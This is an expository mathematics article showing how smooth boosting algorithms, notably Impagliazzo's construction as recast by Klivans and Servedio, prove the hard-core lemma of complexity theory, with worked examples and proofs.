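# Boosting algorithms as proofs of the hard-core lemma

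## Weak learners, mildly hard functions and the statement that links them

Boosting is a machine learning method for turning a procedure that predicts slightly better than a coin flip into one that is nearly always right. The hard-core lemma is a result in computational complexity, the study of how much computing power problems require. By the lemma, if every small circuit gets a yes/no function wrong on some fraction of inputs, then there is a sizeable set of inputs on which somewhat smaller circuits do little better than guess.

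Klivans and Servedio's *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* (1999) showed that boosting and the hard-core lemma use the same argument. Boosting combines weak predictors into a strong one. By contraposition, if a function has no strong predictor, then there is some collection of inputs on which it has no weak predictor either, which is the hard-core lemma.

### Mildly hard functions

A Boolean function f maps each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits to a single bit. A Boolean circuit computes such a function using gates, such as AND and OR, that each combine two bits into one. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which serves here as the measure of computing power. A circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates can compute any function of n bits, so a function can be hard only for circuits smaller than that. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting and the tightness of the hardcore theorem* (Blanc, Hayderi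 and colleagues, 2024) relies on this classical upper bound.

A function f is **δ-hard** for size s if every circuit C with at most s gates satisfies

Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1 − δ,

where x is a uniformly random input. The value of δ cannot exceed ½, because one of the two circuits that ignore the input and always give the same answer is right at least half the time. For small δ the function is only mildly hard. With δ = 0.01 and n = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs, and every circuit within the size limit gets at least 10,486 of them wrong. Some circuit may well get all the others right.

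### One hard set for every circuit

Under this definition, different circuits may fail on different inputs. Kumar (2025) points out in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that it is easy to find a set on which a single circuit does no better than guessing. If the set consists of the 1% of inputs that the circuit gets wrong and an equal number that it gets right, the circuit's accuracy on this 2% of inputs is exactly one half. But another circuit may make its mistakes elsewhere and answer correctly on the whole set. Since the number of circuits of size s grows roughly like s raised to a multiple of s, it is not obvious that one set can be hard for all of them.

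Circuits well below size s must make some of their mistakes on common inputs, because otherwise a majority vote could correct them. Suppose three circuits of s/4 gates err on disjoint sets, each containing 1% of the inputs. At most one circuit is wrong on any given input, so their majority is always right. Computing the majority of three bits takes four more gates, so the combined circuit has 3s/4 + 4 gates, which is at most s when s is at least 16. This circuit computes f on every input, which contradicts the hardness of f.

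The hard-core lemma extends this observation from three circuits to all small circuits at once.

> **Hard-core lemma.** Let f be δ-hard for size s, and let γ > 0. Then there is a set H, containing an Ω(δ) fraction of all inputs, such that every circuit C of size at most s' satisfies Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ ½ + γ for x drawn uniformly from H.

The set H is called a **hard-core set**. Its **density** is the fraction of all inputs that lie in it, and a circuit's **advantage** is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half. The complexity theorist Luca Trevisan, whom Blanc and colleagues quote, called the result "one of the bits of magic of complexity theory".

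The new size s' is smaller than s, and this drop is called the **size loss**. Kumar states the version with the smallest known loss, in which s' is of order sγ²/log(1/δ). For example, if δ = γ = 0.01 and a function is mildly hard for circuits of ten billion gates, then, ignoring the constant factor, the lemma gives a set H on which no circuit of about 150,000 gates is right more than 51% of the time. The function is much harder on H than on all inputs, but only for much smaller circuits.

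Russell Impagliazzo found the lemma and first wrote it down in an informal note of August 1994 for *Complexity Theory*, a workshop volume edited by Skyum (1994). His set had density δ, but he remarked that 2δ would be the natural figure. If f were easy outside a set of density 2δ and no more predictable than a coin flip inside it, the best accuracy would be (1 − 2δ) + ½ · 2δ = 1 − δ, which is the mild hardness assumed at the start. Thomas Holenstein later reached density 2δ, though with a larger size loss, as Kumar notes.

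The converse of the lemma is easy to prove. If every circuit of size s' errs on at least a ½ − γ fraction of a set of density δ, then every such circuit errs on at least a δ(½ − γ) fraction of all inputs, so f is mildly hard for size s'.

### Dense measures and smooth distributions

Proofs of the lemma usually work with weights first and extract a set at the end. A **measure** M gives each input x a weight M(x) between 0 and 1. Impagliazzo's note in Skyum's volume describes it as a "fuzzy" set, to which x belongs with probability M(x). The density of M is its average weight:

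μ(M) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ M(x).

An ordinary set is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Dividing each weight by the total turns the measure M into a probability distribution, D(x) = M(x)/Σ M(x). M is a **hard-core measure** for f if every circuit of size s' has advantage at most γ on inputs drawn from D.

Learning theorists tend to start from the distribution. They call a distribution D **δ-smooth** if no input gets more than 1/δ times its uniform probability, that is, if D(x) ≤ 1/(δ2ⁿ) for every x. With δ = 0.01, an input can have at most 100 times its uniform probability.

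These describe the same object. If M has density at least δ, its total weight is at least δ2ⁿ. Each weight is at most 1, so every D(x) is at most 1/(δ2ⁿ). Conversely, suppose D is δ-smooth and set M(x) = δ2ⁿD(x). Every weight is at most 1 because D is δ-smooth. The probabilities D(x) sum to 1, so the weights sum to δ2ⁿ and the density is exactly δ.

For example, if four inputs have weights 1, 1, ½ and 0, the total is 2.5, the density is 0.625 and the distribution is 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0. The largest probability is 1.6 times the uniform probability of 0.25, and 1.6 is the reciprocal of the density. Halving all four weights would halve the density but leave the distribution unchanged, so Klivans and Servedio associate each distribution with the largest measure that produces it, the one whose top weight is 1. A distribution is δ-smooth exactly when this measure has density at least δ.

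Impagliazzo turned a hard-core measure M into a hard-core set by including each input x independently with probability M(x). For any fixed circuit, the advantage on the random set depends on a very large number of independent choices, so it is close to the advantage on M except with tiny probability. If s' is sufficiently far below 2ⁿ/n, there are few enough circuits of size s' that these probabilities add up to well below 1, so some set works against all the circuits at once. A measure on which circuits have advantage at most γ thus yields a set, at least as dense, on which they have advantage at most 2γ. Impagliazzo considered the conversion from measure to set a technicality and expected the measure to be enough for every application.

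### Weak learning and strong learning

Boosting comes from the theory of learning from random examples that Leslie Valiant set out in 1984. The learner receives pairs (x, f(x)), where x is drawn from some distribution D and f is the unknown function that labels the inputs, and outputs a predictor called a hypothesis. A **strong learner** can bring the error on D below any target, with high probability and in a reasonable amount of time, for every D. A **weak learner** must also succeed on every distribution, but its hypothesis only needs advantage γ on D, where γ may be small.

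Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether everything that is weakly learnable is also strongly learnable. There were reasons to doubt this. Kearns had argued against the obvious approach of running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, because the learner could return much the same hypothesis each time if the distribution didn't change. Kearns and Valiant had also shown that weak learnability does not imply strong learnability on the uniform distribution alone, where monotone functions (those whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1) are weakly but not strongly learnable.

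Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer is nonetheless yes when the weak learner works on all distributions. His construction calls the weak learner three times:

- On the original distribution, it returns a hypothesis h₁.
- On a distribution reweighted so that h₁ is right exactly half the time, it returns h₂. Since h₁ is useless there, h₂ has to carry new information.
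- On the inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree, it returns h₃.

The output is the majority vote of the three hypotheses. If each has error at most α on its own distribution, the vote has error at most 3α² − 2α³ on the original one. An error of 40% becomes 35.2%, and treating the vote as a new weak learner reduces that to about 28.4%. Repeating the step makes the error as low as desired. Progress is slow at first when the advantage is small (49% becomes 48.5%), but the improvement compounds.

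Later boosters use a simple loop instead of recursion. Klivans and Servedio describe the common pattern. The booster starts with the original distribution and calls the weak learner. It then shifts weight towards the inputs that the hypotheses so far predict badly and calls the weak learner again. One call and one reweighting make up a **round**. After enough rounds, the booster combines all the hypotheses, typically by majority vote, into a predictor with error at most δ.

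All of this depends on the **weak-learning condition**: on every distribution that the booster may produce, some available predictor has advantage γ. AdaBoost, the best-known booster, can put most of its weight on a few examples, as Blanc and colleagues note, so its weak learner must succeed even on extremely lopsided distributions. A smooth booster produces only smooth distributions, so its weak learner has to succeed only on those.

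### The two statements side by side

The hard-core lemma starts from hardness and ends with a dense measure. Its contrapositive runs the other way:

> Suppose that for every measure of density at least δ, some circuit of size s' has advantage greater than γ on that measure. Then some circuit of size s has error below δ on the uniform distribution.

Compare what a smooth booster does when it starts from the uniform distribution:

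> If on every δ-smooth distribution a weak learner returns a hypothesis with advantage at least γ, the booster outputs a combined hypothesis with error at most δ.

Apart from the vocabulary, and a strict inequality where the other statement has a weak one, these match clause by clause.

| Hard-core lemma, in the contrapositive | Smooth boosting |
|---|---|
| the function f | the target that labels the examples |
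| a measure of density at least δ | a δ-smooth distribution |
| a circuit of size s' with advantage γ | the hypothesis from one round |
| a circuit of size s with error below δ | the combined hypothesis |
| the ratio s/s' | roughly, the number of rounds |

The last row accounts for the size loss, because a circuit that takes a vote among T smaller circuits has to contain all T of them. So s has to be at least T times s', plus the gates for the vote. Klivans and Servedio's general conversion theorem gives the exact relation for any booster of the usual form.

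Smoothness matters because the contrapositive supplies circuits only for measures of density at least δ. A booster that used a sparser distribution might find no circuit with any advantage there, and the proof would then fail. The lecture notes *Lecture 21* (Rubinfeld and Forbes, 2012) express the rest of the translation in terms of hardness. A function is not very hard if some small circuit weakly predicts it, and not even slightly hard if some circuit strongly predicts it. Boosting turns weak prediction on all the relevant distributions into strong prediction, so a function that is slightly hard must be very hard on at least one of those distributions.

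The remaining difference is that a learner has to find its hypotheses, which takes time and examples, whereas the lemma only requires that the circuits exist.

### Origins

Schapire had already used that difference in 1990. Near the end of his paper, he considered a function f that no family of polynomial-size circuits (size bounded by a fixed power of n) can compute exactly. Suppose that on every distribution some small circuit had a slight advantage. Then a search through all small circuits would count as a weak learner. The search takes exponential time, but only the size of the final hypothesis matters here, and boosting would yield a small circuit that computes f exactly. No such circuit exists, so Schapire concluded that f has distributions on which small circuits cannot gain that slight advantage. Klivans and Servedio credit him with first noticing that boosting implies the existence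 of hard distributions.

His result does not bound how concentrated those distributions are, because his assumption is too weak to give such a bound. A function may be impossible to compute exactly and still agree with an easy function on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs, so that only those few inputs can be hard. The hard-core lemma makes the stronger assumption that every easy function errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, and this gives a hard set with density of order δ.

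Impagliazzo came to the lemma, published in 1995, by asking how hard it is to compute the exclusive-or (the parity) of f on k independent inputs if f is mildly hard. Andrew Yao's XOR lemma had already answered this question, and the hard-core set gives a new proof of it based on a simple idea. If at least one of the k inputs falls in H, a small circuit can do little better than guess the value of f on that input, so it can do little better than guess the parity of all k. With a hard-core set of density 0.01 and k = 500, the chance that every input misses H is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At density 0.02, half as many inputs would be enough, and Impagliazzo accordingly notes that his proof needs about twice as many inputs as Yao's lemma.

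Klivans and Servedio presented the correspondence between boosting and hard-core constructions at the FOCS conference in 1999 (journal version in Klivans and Servedio, 2003). They recognised that Impagliazzo's construction is a boosting algorithm when the starting distribution is uniform. They also identified two quantities common to all hard-core constructions and boosters, the number of rounds and the largest weight that any of the distributions puts on a single input. Boosters of the time needed fewer rounds than the hard-core constructions, but their distributions had a larger maximum weight.

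## Impagliazzo's construction run as a boosting algorithm

Klivans and Servedio wrote Impagliazzo's proof of the hard-core lemma as a short procedure called IHA and compared its loop with that of a booster. The procedure takes the function f, the target error δ and the advantage γ. Each pass adds one small circuit to a collection, and the output is the collection's majority vote, which has error below δ. If the procedure reaches weights on which no small circuit has advantage γ, those weights form a hard-core measure.

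### The procedure

During a run, every input x has a score N(x) and a weight M(x).

1. Set every score to 0 and every weight to 1.
2. If the density of M is below δ, stop and output the majority vote of the circuits chosen so far.
3. Otherwise, choose a circuit C of size at most s' whose advantage on M is at least γ.
4. Add 1 to N(x) at each input where C(x) = f(x), and subtract 1 at each input where C(x) ≠ f(x).
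5. Recompute every weight from its score by the rule below, and go back to step 2.

> M(x) = 1 if N(x) ≤ 0
>
> M(x) = 1 − δγN(x) if 0 < N(x) < 1/(δγ)
>
> M(x) = 0 if N(x) ≥ 1/(δγ)

The score of an input x is the number of circuits that are right on x minus the number that are wrong. If seven of ten circuits are right, the score is 4. Klivans and Servedio call this the margin by which the majority vote predicts f(x) correctly.

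The rule in step 5 gives full weight to every input on which the vote is wrong or tied. When the vote is right, the weight falls as the lead of right circuits over wrong ones grows, and it reaches zero at a lead of 1/(δγ). With δ = 1/8 and γ = 0.05, for example, each point of lead reduces the weight by 1/160, so an input has no weight once the right circuits outnumber the wrong ones by 160. It can regain weight later, because each new circuit that is wrong on it reduces the lead.

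No weight exceeds 1. An input that all the circuits get wrong has the same weight as one on which they are evenly split. This cap makes the final vote easy to analyse.

### Why the final vote is accurate

Suppose the run stops because the density has fallen below δ, and let E be the set of inputs on which the majority vote is wrong. On each of these inputs at least half the circuits are wrong, so the score is at most 0 and the weight is exactly 1. The size of E is therefore at most the total weight, and

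|E|/2ⁿ ≤ μ(M) < δ.

The vote's tie-breaking rule doesn't matter, because a tied input also has weight 1 and the bound already counts it as an error.

The bound is often loose, because the density also includes inputs on which the vote is right by a small margin. *6.842 Randomness and Computation, Lecture 20* (Rubinfeld and Schneider, 2012) presents the same algorithm as a booster and lets it stop as soon as the vote is right on a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, which can happen long before the density falls below δ.

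### Why the run ends

We still have to show that if step 3 always succeeds, the density must eventually fall below δ. We prove this by adding up one quantity in two ways.

An input's gain in a round is its current weight if the chosen circuit is right on it, and minus that weight if the circuit is wrong. The circuit is right on at least a ½ + γ fraction of the total weight and wrong on at most ½ − γ, so the gains in a round sum to at least 2γ times the total weight. The total weight is at least δ2ⁿ while the run continues, so the average gain per input is at least 2δγ in each round and at least 2δγT over T rounds.

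A single input cannot keep gaining at this rate indefinitely. If the circuits are mostly right on it, its weight drops to zero and it stops gaining. If its score goes up and down, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Rubinfeld and Forbes prove the exact bound with what they call an elevator argument. The number of times an elevator rider goes up from floor k to floor k + 1 differs by at most one from the number of times the rider goes back down from k + 1 to k. The same is true of an input's score, because it also moves one step at a time.

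To see the cancellation, suppose that the weight falls by a quarter per point. (Real runs have a much gentler slope.) An input might then go through these five rounds:

| Round | Score before | Weight | Circuit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | right | +0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | wrong | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | right | +0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | right | +0.5 |

The score rises from 1 to 2 in round 2 and falls back to 1 in round 3. Together these two rounds contribute 0.25, the difference between the weights at neighbouring scores. Rounds 1, 4 and 5 together raise the score from 0 to 3 and contribute 2.25.

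In general, we match each climb from k to k + 1 with a drop from k + 1 to k. The climb gains the weight at score k and the drop loses the weight at score k + 1, so a matched pair contributes at most δγ. T rounds contain at most T/2 pairs, so the pairs contribute at most δγT/2 in total.

The unmatched steps all go in the same direction. If they go down, they are losses and an upper bound can ignore them. If they go up, they pass each floor once, starting from 0, with gains of 1, 1 − δγ, 1 − 2δγ and so on until the weight reaches zero. These add up to at most 1/(δγ). An input's total gain over T rounds is therefore at most

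1/(δγ) + δγT/2.

Since the average gain is at least 2δγT,

2δγT ≤ 1/(δγ) + δγT/2, and so T ≤ 2/(3δ²γ²).

The run thus ends within O(1/(δ²γ²)) rounds. The limit is 17,066 rounds for δ = 1/8 and γ = 0.05, and about 67 million for δ = γ = 0.01.

### Why the weights fall gradually

The counting argument would give no bound on the number of rounds if we simply gave weight 1 to the inputs that the vote gets wrong or ties on, and weight 0 to all the others. Consider an input on which the circuits are alternately right and wrong. It gains 1 at score 0, where its weight is 1, and loses nothing at score 1, where its weight is 0. It therefore gains half a point per round on average, indefinitely, although the correct answer never leads the vote by more than one.

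The same calculation works for any slope. If each point of lead reduces the weight by β, the inequality becomes 2δγT ≤ 1/β + βT/2. This gives no bound when β is 4δγ or more. A very small β gives a weak bound, because each input can then gain a lot before it drops out. The best choice is β = 2δγ, which gives T ≤ 1/(2δ²γ²). Rubinfeld and Schneider's version has this slope once their notation is converted (they write the weak learner's accuracy as ½ + γ/2). The slope δγ in IHA makes the bound a third larger.

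### What the round bound gives for circuits

The output contains T circuits of size s' and a majority vote on T bits, which takes a number of gates proportional to T. If f is δ-hard for size s and the whole output fits into s gates, the output cannot have error below δ. Step 3 must therefore fail before the run finishes. This gives Impagliazzo's version of the hard-core lemma, with density δ and s' of order δ²γ²s.

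The scores and weights add nothing to the size of the final circuit. They only determine which circuits go into the vote, so the final circuit does not have to compute them. Computing them would take a very large circuit, because it requires the value of f on every input.

Even so, the size loss is large. Again ignoring constant factors, if δ = γ = 0.01 and s is ten billion gates, then δ²γ²s is only 100 gates. The best known version of the lemma gives about 150,000, because it uses boosters that need fewer rounds.

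### The matching parts of a booster

Klivans and Servedio compared IHA with the general pattern that they had described for boosters.

| IHA | Booster |
|---|---|
| weight 1 on every input | the uniform distribution at the start |
| a circuit with advantage γ on M | the hypothesis that the weak learner returns |
| the score N(x) | the record of how well earlier hypotheses predict x |
| the new weights, divided by their total | the distribution for the next round |
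| majority vote of the circuits | the combined hypothesis, with error at most δ |

Because of the first row, IHA as written is a booster only when the starting distribution is uniform. In that case it is smooth, because it stops once the measure's density falls below δ and so never needs a circuit for a sparser measure.

IHA takes f as a complete table of values, whereas a learner sees only random examples. Rubinfeld and Schneider solve this with a filter. The learner draws a uniformly random example (x, f(x)), counts how many of its earlier hypotheses are right and wrong on x, and computes the weight M(x) from the difference. It then keeps the example with probability M(x). The examples it keeps follow the distribution M(x)/Σ M(x), so it can pass them directly to the weak learner.

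Density matters in practice because the learner draws 1/μ(M) examples on average for each one the filter keeps. As long as the density is at least δ, this average is at most 1/δ, or 100 draws for δ = 0.01. If it rises above 1/δ, the density has fallen below δ and the vote is already accurate enough.

IHA changes its weights much more slowly than Schapire's construction, which removes the first hypothesis's whole advantage in one reweighting. One round of IHA lowers the weight of an input by at most δγ, so a circuit with a large advantage keeps most of it, and step 3 may select the same circuit many times. This repetition is useful, unlike the kind Kearns had objected to, because each selection gives the circuit one more vote and slightly lowers the weight of the inputs it gets right. Eventually the circuit's advantage falls below γ. If no other circuit has advantage γ at that point, the run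 is stuck.

### When step 3 fails

If the run is stuck, no circuit of size s' has advantage γ on the current measure. Its density is at least δ, because otherwise the run would have stopped in step 2. The current measure is therefore a hard-core measure, which the procedure has constructed explicitly.

Every run thus ends in one of two ways within 2/(3δ²γ²) rounds. *Learning Models of Mathematical Objects* (holdenlee, 2017), a set of notes from a Simons Institute working group, summarises the alternatives as "either weak learner fails or strong learner works". Learning theory assumes that the weak learner does not fail, while the hard-core lemma assumes that no strong predictor exists. In the notes, the weak learner searches exhaustively through the allowed predictors, so it fails only if none of them has the required advantage. A less thorough learner might fail because it missed one.

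*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) states the hard-core lemma in this either-or form for an arbitrary class of predictors. At least one of two cases holds. In the easy case, a thresholded average of O(log(1/δ)/γ²) predictors from the class is correct on at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs. In the hard case, there is a hard-core measure of density at least 2δ. IHA gives the same two alternatives, but it needs more predictors and yields a less dense measure.

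### A run on three bits

A small example shows a run that gets stuck. The inputs are triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) in which each coordinate is +1 or −1, so there are eight of them. The function is

f(x) = x₁ if x₃ = +1, and f(x) = x₁x₂ if x₃ = −1.

The allowed predictors are the two constants, the three coordinates and their negations, instead of all circuits up to some size. The target error is δ = 1/8 and the required advantage is γ = 0.05, so a predictor must be right on at least 55% of the weight.

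The predictor x₁ errs only on (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1), so its accuracy under the uniform distribution is 0.75. The constants, x₂, x₃ and their negations all have accuracy exactly ½. Flipping x₁ always changes f but never changes these predictors, so each of them is right on exactly one of any two inputs that differ only in x₁. The negation of x₁ has accuracy 0.25. Step 3 therefore has to choose x₁.

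After the first round, six inputs have score 1 and weight 159/160, and the other two have score −1 and weight 1. The two inputs in each pair still have equal weights, because whether x₁ is right depends only on x₂ and x₃. So the predictors that ignore x₁ still have accuracy ½, and x₁ is again the only possible choice. The same holds in every later round, so after t rounds the six inputs have weight w = 1 − t/160, and x₁ has accuracy 6w/(6w + 2).

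| Rounds completed | Weight of the six inputs | Weight of the other two | Accuracy of x₁ | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.692 | 0.813 |
| 80 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.625 |
| 94 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.553 | 0.559 |
| 95 | 0.406 | 1 | 0.549 | 0.555 |

After 94 rounds x₁ still just meets the requirement, but after 95 no predictor does. The run stops at a density of 0.555, which is far above δ = 0.125 and just below the largest possible for this γ. The final weights are a hard-core measure. Under the corresponding distribution, each of the six inputs has probability 0.092 and each of the other two has probability 0.225, or 1.8 times the uniform value.

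At this point the majority vote is over 95 copies of x₁, so it equals x₁ and errs on a quarter of the inputs, which is twice the target error.

No choice of predictors could have prevented this. On eight inputs, an error below 1/8 means no errors, and no weighted vote of the allowed predictors computes f exactly. When x₃ = −1, any such vote has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c, and f is the product x₁x₂. To match f, the vote would have to be positive at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). This is impossible because the vote's values at each pair of points sum to 2c, which would have to be both positive and negative. In the terms of the lemma, f is 1/8-hard for votes of the allowed predictors.

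However, if x₁ gets two votes and x₂, x₃ and the constant −1 get one each, the combined vote is wrong only at (−1, −1, −1). Its accuracy on the hard-core measure is 77%, although no single predictor reaches 55% there. A combination of predictors can therefore do well on a measure that is hard for each of them individually, which is the size loss on a very small scale. The vote also shows that the two cases in Gopalan and colleagues' statement can both hold at once, since for δ = 1/8 the easy case allows one error and the hard case requires a density of only 0.25.

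### The same weights as noise

Gopalan and colleagues interpret a hard-core measure M as label noise instead of a change in how often each input appears. They keep the inputs uniform and flip the label f(x) with probability (1 − M(x))/2, so an input with weight 1 keeps its label and an input with weight 0 gets a random one. They call this rule a masking channel if no allowed predictor can distinguish the noisy labels from coin flips, up to a small error.

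In the three-bit example, the rule flips the labels of the six inputs with probability 0.297 and leaves the other two labels unchanged, so on average it flips 22.3% of labels. The predictor x₁ agrees with the noisy labels 52.7% of the time, and the predictors that ignore x₁ agree exactly half the time.

This explains why a dense hard-core measure makes a function mildly hard. Every allowed predictor errs on at least 47.3% of the noisy labels, and the noise accounts for at most 22.3 percentage points of that error. So every allowed predictor errs on at least 25% of the true labels, and x₁ errs on exactly 25%. When the measure is denser, less noise is enough to make the labels nearly unpredictable, so the lower bound on the true error is larger.

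### A run that succeeds

A richer set of predictors changes the outcome. Keep f, δ and γ, and add the products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and −x₁x₂x₃ to the list. Like x₁, each of the three has accuracy 0.75 under the uniform distribution. The four predictors make their errors on different inputs:

| Predictor | Wrong when (x₂, x₃) is |
|---|---|
| x₁ | (−1, −1) |
| x₁x₂ | (−1, +1) |
| x₁x₃ | (+1, −1) |
| −x₁x₂x₃ | (+1, +1) |

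On every input, exactly three of the four are right. Their average accuracy is therefore 0.75 on any measure, so at least one has advantage 0.25 or more. The weak-learning condition holds and step 3 cannot fail.

If step 3 always takes the most accurate predictor, the run goes through the four in turn, because the inputs that one predictor gets wrong then weigh slightly more than the rest, which favours the predictors that are right on them. Four rounds raise every score by 2. After 280 rounds all eight scores are 140, all the weights are 1/8 and the density is exactly δ. The run continues because the density must fall below δ. One more round reduces it to 0.122 and the run stops. Every score is then at least 139, so the vote is right on all eight inputs.

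The limit of 17,066 rounds for these values of δ and γ assumes an advantage of 0.05 and a density of 1/8 in every round, but here the advantage is at least 0.25 and the density starts at 1. After three rounds, at least two of the three predictions for each input are correct, so the vote is perfect. Rubinfeld and Schneider's version checks the accuracy of the vote directly, so it would stop after round three.

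## Converting any booster into a hard-core set

A stuck run of IHA yields a hard-core measure because a completed run would yield a circuit too accurate for a δ-hard function. This argument does not depend on IHA's particular weights. Klivans and Servedio therefore stated it for an arbitrary booster, described by three numbers that may depend on δ and γ:

- k is the largest number of times the booster calls the weak learner.
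- d is the largest factor by which any of its distributions raises an input above its uniform probability.
- h is the number of gates in the circuit that combines the hypotheses.

> **Conversion theorem.** Let f be δ-hard for size s. Suppose a booster with parameters k, d and h, started on the uniform distribution, turns advantage γ into error below δ. Then there is a measure of density at least 1/d on which every circuit of size at most s' = (s − h)/k has advantage at most γ.

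### Carrying out the conversion

1. Fix δ and γ, and find k from the booster's analysis. If one booster serves as the weak learner for another, multiply their numbers of calls.
2. Find d. The bound has to hold for any hypotheses with advantage γ that the weak learner might return, not only for typical ones. For nested boosters, the two factors multiply.
3. Count the gates h. The combining circuit may use only the outputs of the hypotheses. If it needs f(x) as an input, the conversion fails.
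4. Compute the density 1/d and the size s' = (s − h)/k. If s' is below one gate or 1/d is close to 1/2ⁿ, the resulting lemma says almost nothing.
5. If the application needs a set, draw one at random from the measure. This doubles the bound on the advantage to 2γ.

For example, IHA with δ = 1/8 and γ = 0.05 calls the weak learner at most 17,066 times and passes it only measures of density at least 1/8, so k = 17,066 and d = 8. A majority vote takes about five gates per vote, so h is about 85,000. If s is a billion gates, s' is about 58,590. The combining circuit lowers s' by only about 5.

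The conversion can fail when a booster needs a large circuit to combine its hypotheses. The notes by holdenlee describe a booster that sorts the inputs into blocks by the outputs of all the hypotheses so far and predicts the more common value of f in each block. Its measures have density at least 2δ, which is better than IHA's guarantee, and it needs at most 1/(δ²γ²) rounds. But its final prediction can be any function of k bits, which may take on the order of 2ᵏ/k gates. With δ = 1/8 and γ = 0.05, k can be as large as 25,600. Then h is far larger than s, so the theorem gives no hard-core measure.

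### The proof

Suppose no measure of the required kind exists. Then for every measure of density at least 1/d, some circuit of size at most s' has advantage greater than γ.

A distribution that gives no input more than d times its uniform probability corresponds to a measure of density at least 1/d. So the assumption guarantees a circuit for every distribution the booster can produce.

We run the booster on f, starting from the uniform distribution. Whenever it calls the weak learner on a distribution Dₜ, we return the circuit Cₜ that the assumption supplies for Dₜ. Each Cₜ has advantage at least γ on Dₜ, so the booster's guarantee implies that its final hypothesis has error below δ.

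The final hypothesis contains at most k circuits of size s', together with the h gates that combine them. Its size is at most

ks' + h = s.

This is a circuit of size at most s with error below δ, which contradicts the assumption that f is δ-hard for size s. So a hard-core measure of density at least 1/d must exist.

The number d matters when the booster makes a call, because the assumption doesn't cover measures sparser than 1/d. We use k and h only at the end to count the gates. Blanc and colleagues showed that this kind of size loss is unavoidable for some functions.

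Many boosters guarantee error at most δ, but the contradiction requires error strictly below δ. The error on 2ⁿ inputs is always a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, so running the booster with a target very slightly below δ is enough.

The conversion also works for boosters that make random choices. Learning requires such a booster to succeed with high probability, but the proof needs only one successful run, so Klivans and Servedio require only a nonzero probability that the distributions all respect the bound d and the final hypothesis is accurate. The combining circuit may also use random bits, as in one of the boosters they consider, because some fixed choice of those bits works well enough.

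The argument can also run forwards, as it does when a run of IHA gets stuck. If the weak learner searches through all circuits of size s', then in any run that respects the bound d the search must fail at some point, and the distribution on which it fails gives the hard-core measure. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) describes all known uniform constructions of hard-core measures as essentially boosting algorithms of this kind.

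### Why the weak learner need only exist

The circuits C₁, C₂, … only have to exist; the proof does not have to find them. If they exist, so does the combined circuit, which contradicts δ-hardness because δ-hardness means that no accurate circuit of size s exists.

Kale (2007), in *Boosting and hard-core set constructions*, makes this explicit by having the weak learner output a circuit "which exists, by our assumption above". Finding that circuit could be infeasible. With 100 gates and 20 input bits, an exhaustive search would have to test up to about 10⁵³⁶ possible wirings, each on more than a million inputs.

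The booster doesn't have to be practical either. Kale gives it all 2ⁿ labelled pairs (x, f(x)) as its training sample, so there are no unseen inputs, and the error on the sample equals the error on the uniform distribution. As with IHA, computing the weights doesn't add to the size of the final circuit.

The result is about circuits, not algorithms that produce them. Complexity theorists call such a result **non-uniform** because it allows a separate circuit for each input length without requiring a common procedure for constructing them.

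A uniform version of the lemma requires the weak learner to be an efficient algorithm. Barak, Hardt and Kale, in *The Uniform Hardcore Lemma via Approximate Bregman Projections*, assume such an algorithm A that, for every measure of density δ, returns a small circuit with advantage γ. They construct an efficient algorithm that calls A, looks up values of f, and returns a circuit with error at most δ.

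By the contrapositive, if no efficient algorithm can produce an accurate circuit for f in this way, then every efficient A fails on some measure of density δ, though different algorithms may fail on different measures. The non-uniform lemma gives a single measure that is hard for every circuit of size s', but it assumes that no accurate circuit exists.

### From a measure to a set

The theorem gives weights, but the hard-core lemma requires a set. Following Impagliazzo, we construct a random set S by including each input x independently with probability M(x). The expected size of S is the total weight of M, so its expected density is μ(M), which we write as μ. It remains to show that a single S is hard for every circuit of size s'.

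Fix a circuit C, and let R(x) be +1 if C(x) = f(x) and −1 otherwise. If C has accuracy ½ + a on S, the average of R over S is 2a. So C has advantage greater than 2γ on S exactly when

Σ (R(x) − 4γ) > 0, where the sum is over the inputs x in S.

C has advantage at most γ on M, so the expected sum of R(x) over S is at most 2γμ2ⁿ. The 4γ terms have expected sum 4γμ2ⁿ, so the expected sum of R(x) − 4γ over S is at most −2γμ2ⁿ. C can reach advantage 2γ on S only if this sum exceeds its expectation by at least 2γμ2ⁿ.

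Each input contributes either 0 or R(x) − 4γ, depending on whether it is in S. We can assume that γ is below ¼, because otherwise an advantage of at most 2γ says nothing. These two values then differ by at most 2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded quantities, gives

Pr[C has advantage greater than 2γ on S] ≤ exp(−2γ²μ²2ⁿ).

The next step is to count the circuits. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two bits, and each of its two inputs comes from one of at most n + s' sources. There are therefore at most (16(n + s')²)^s' circuits of size s'. By the **union bound**, the probability that at least one of them has advantage greater than 2γ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

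(16(n + s')²)^s' · exp(−2γ²μ²2ⁿ).

In the earlier example, δ = γ = 0.01 and s' = 150,000. If n = 48 and μ = 0.01, there are at most about e^(4.0 million) circuits, and the probability that a random S fails to be hard for a given circuit is at most about e^(−5.6 million). The product of these bounds is negligible, so almost every random S is hard for all the circuits.

The set S must also be large enough. The number of inputs in S is a sum of independent yes/no choices, and the median of such a sum differs from its mean by less than one. So with probability at least ½, S contains at least μ2ⁿ inputs, rounded down if necessary. The probability that some circuit does too well on S is far below ½, so some choice of S is both large and hard.

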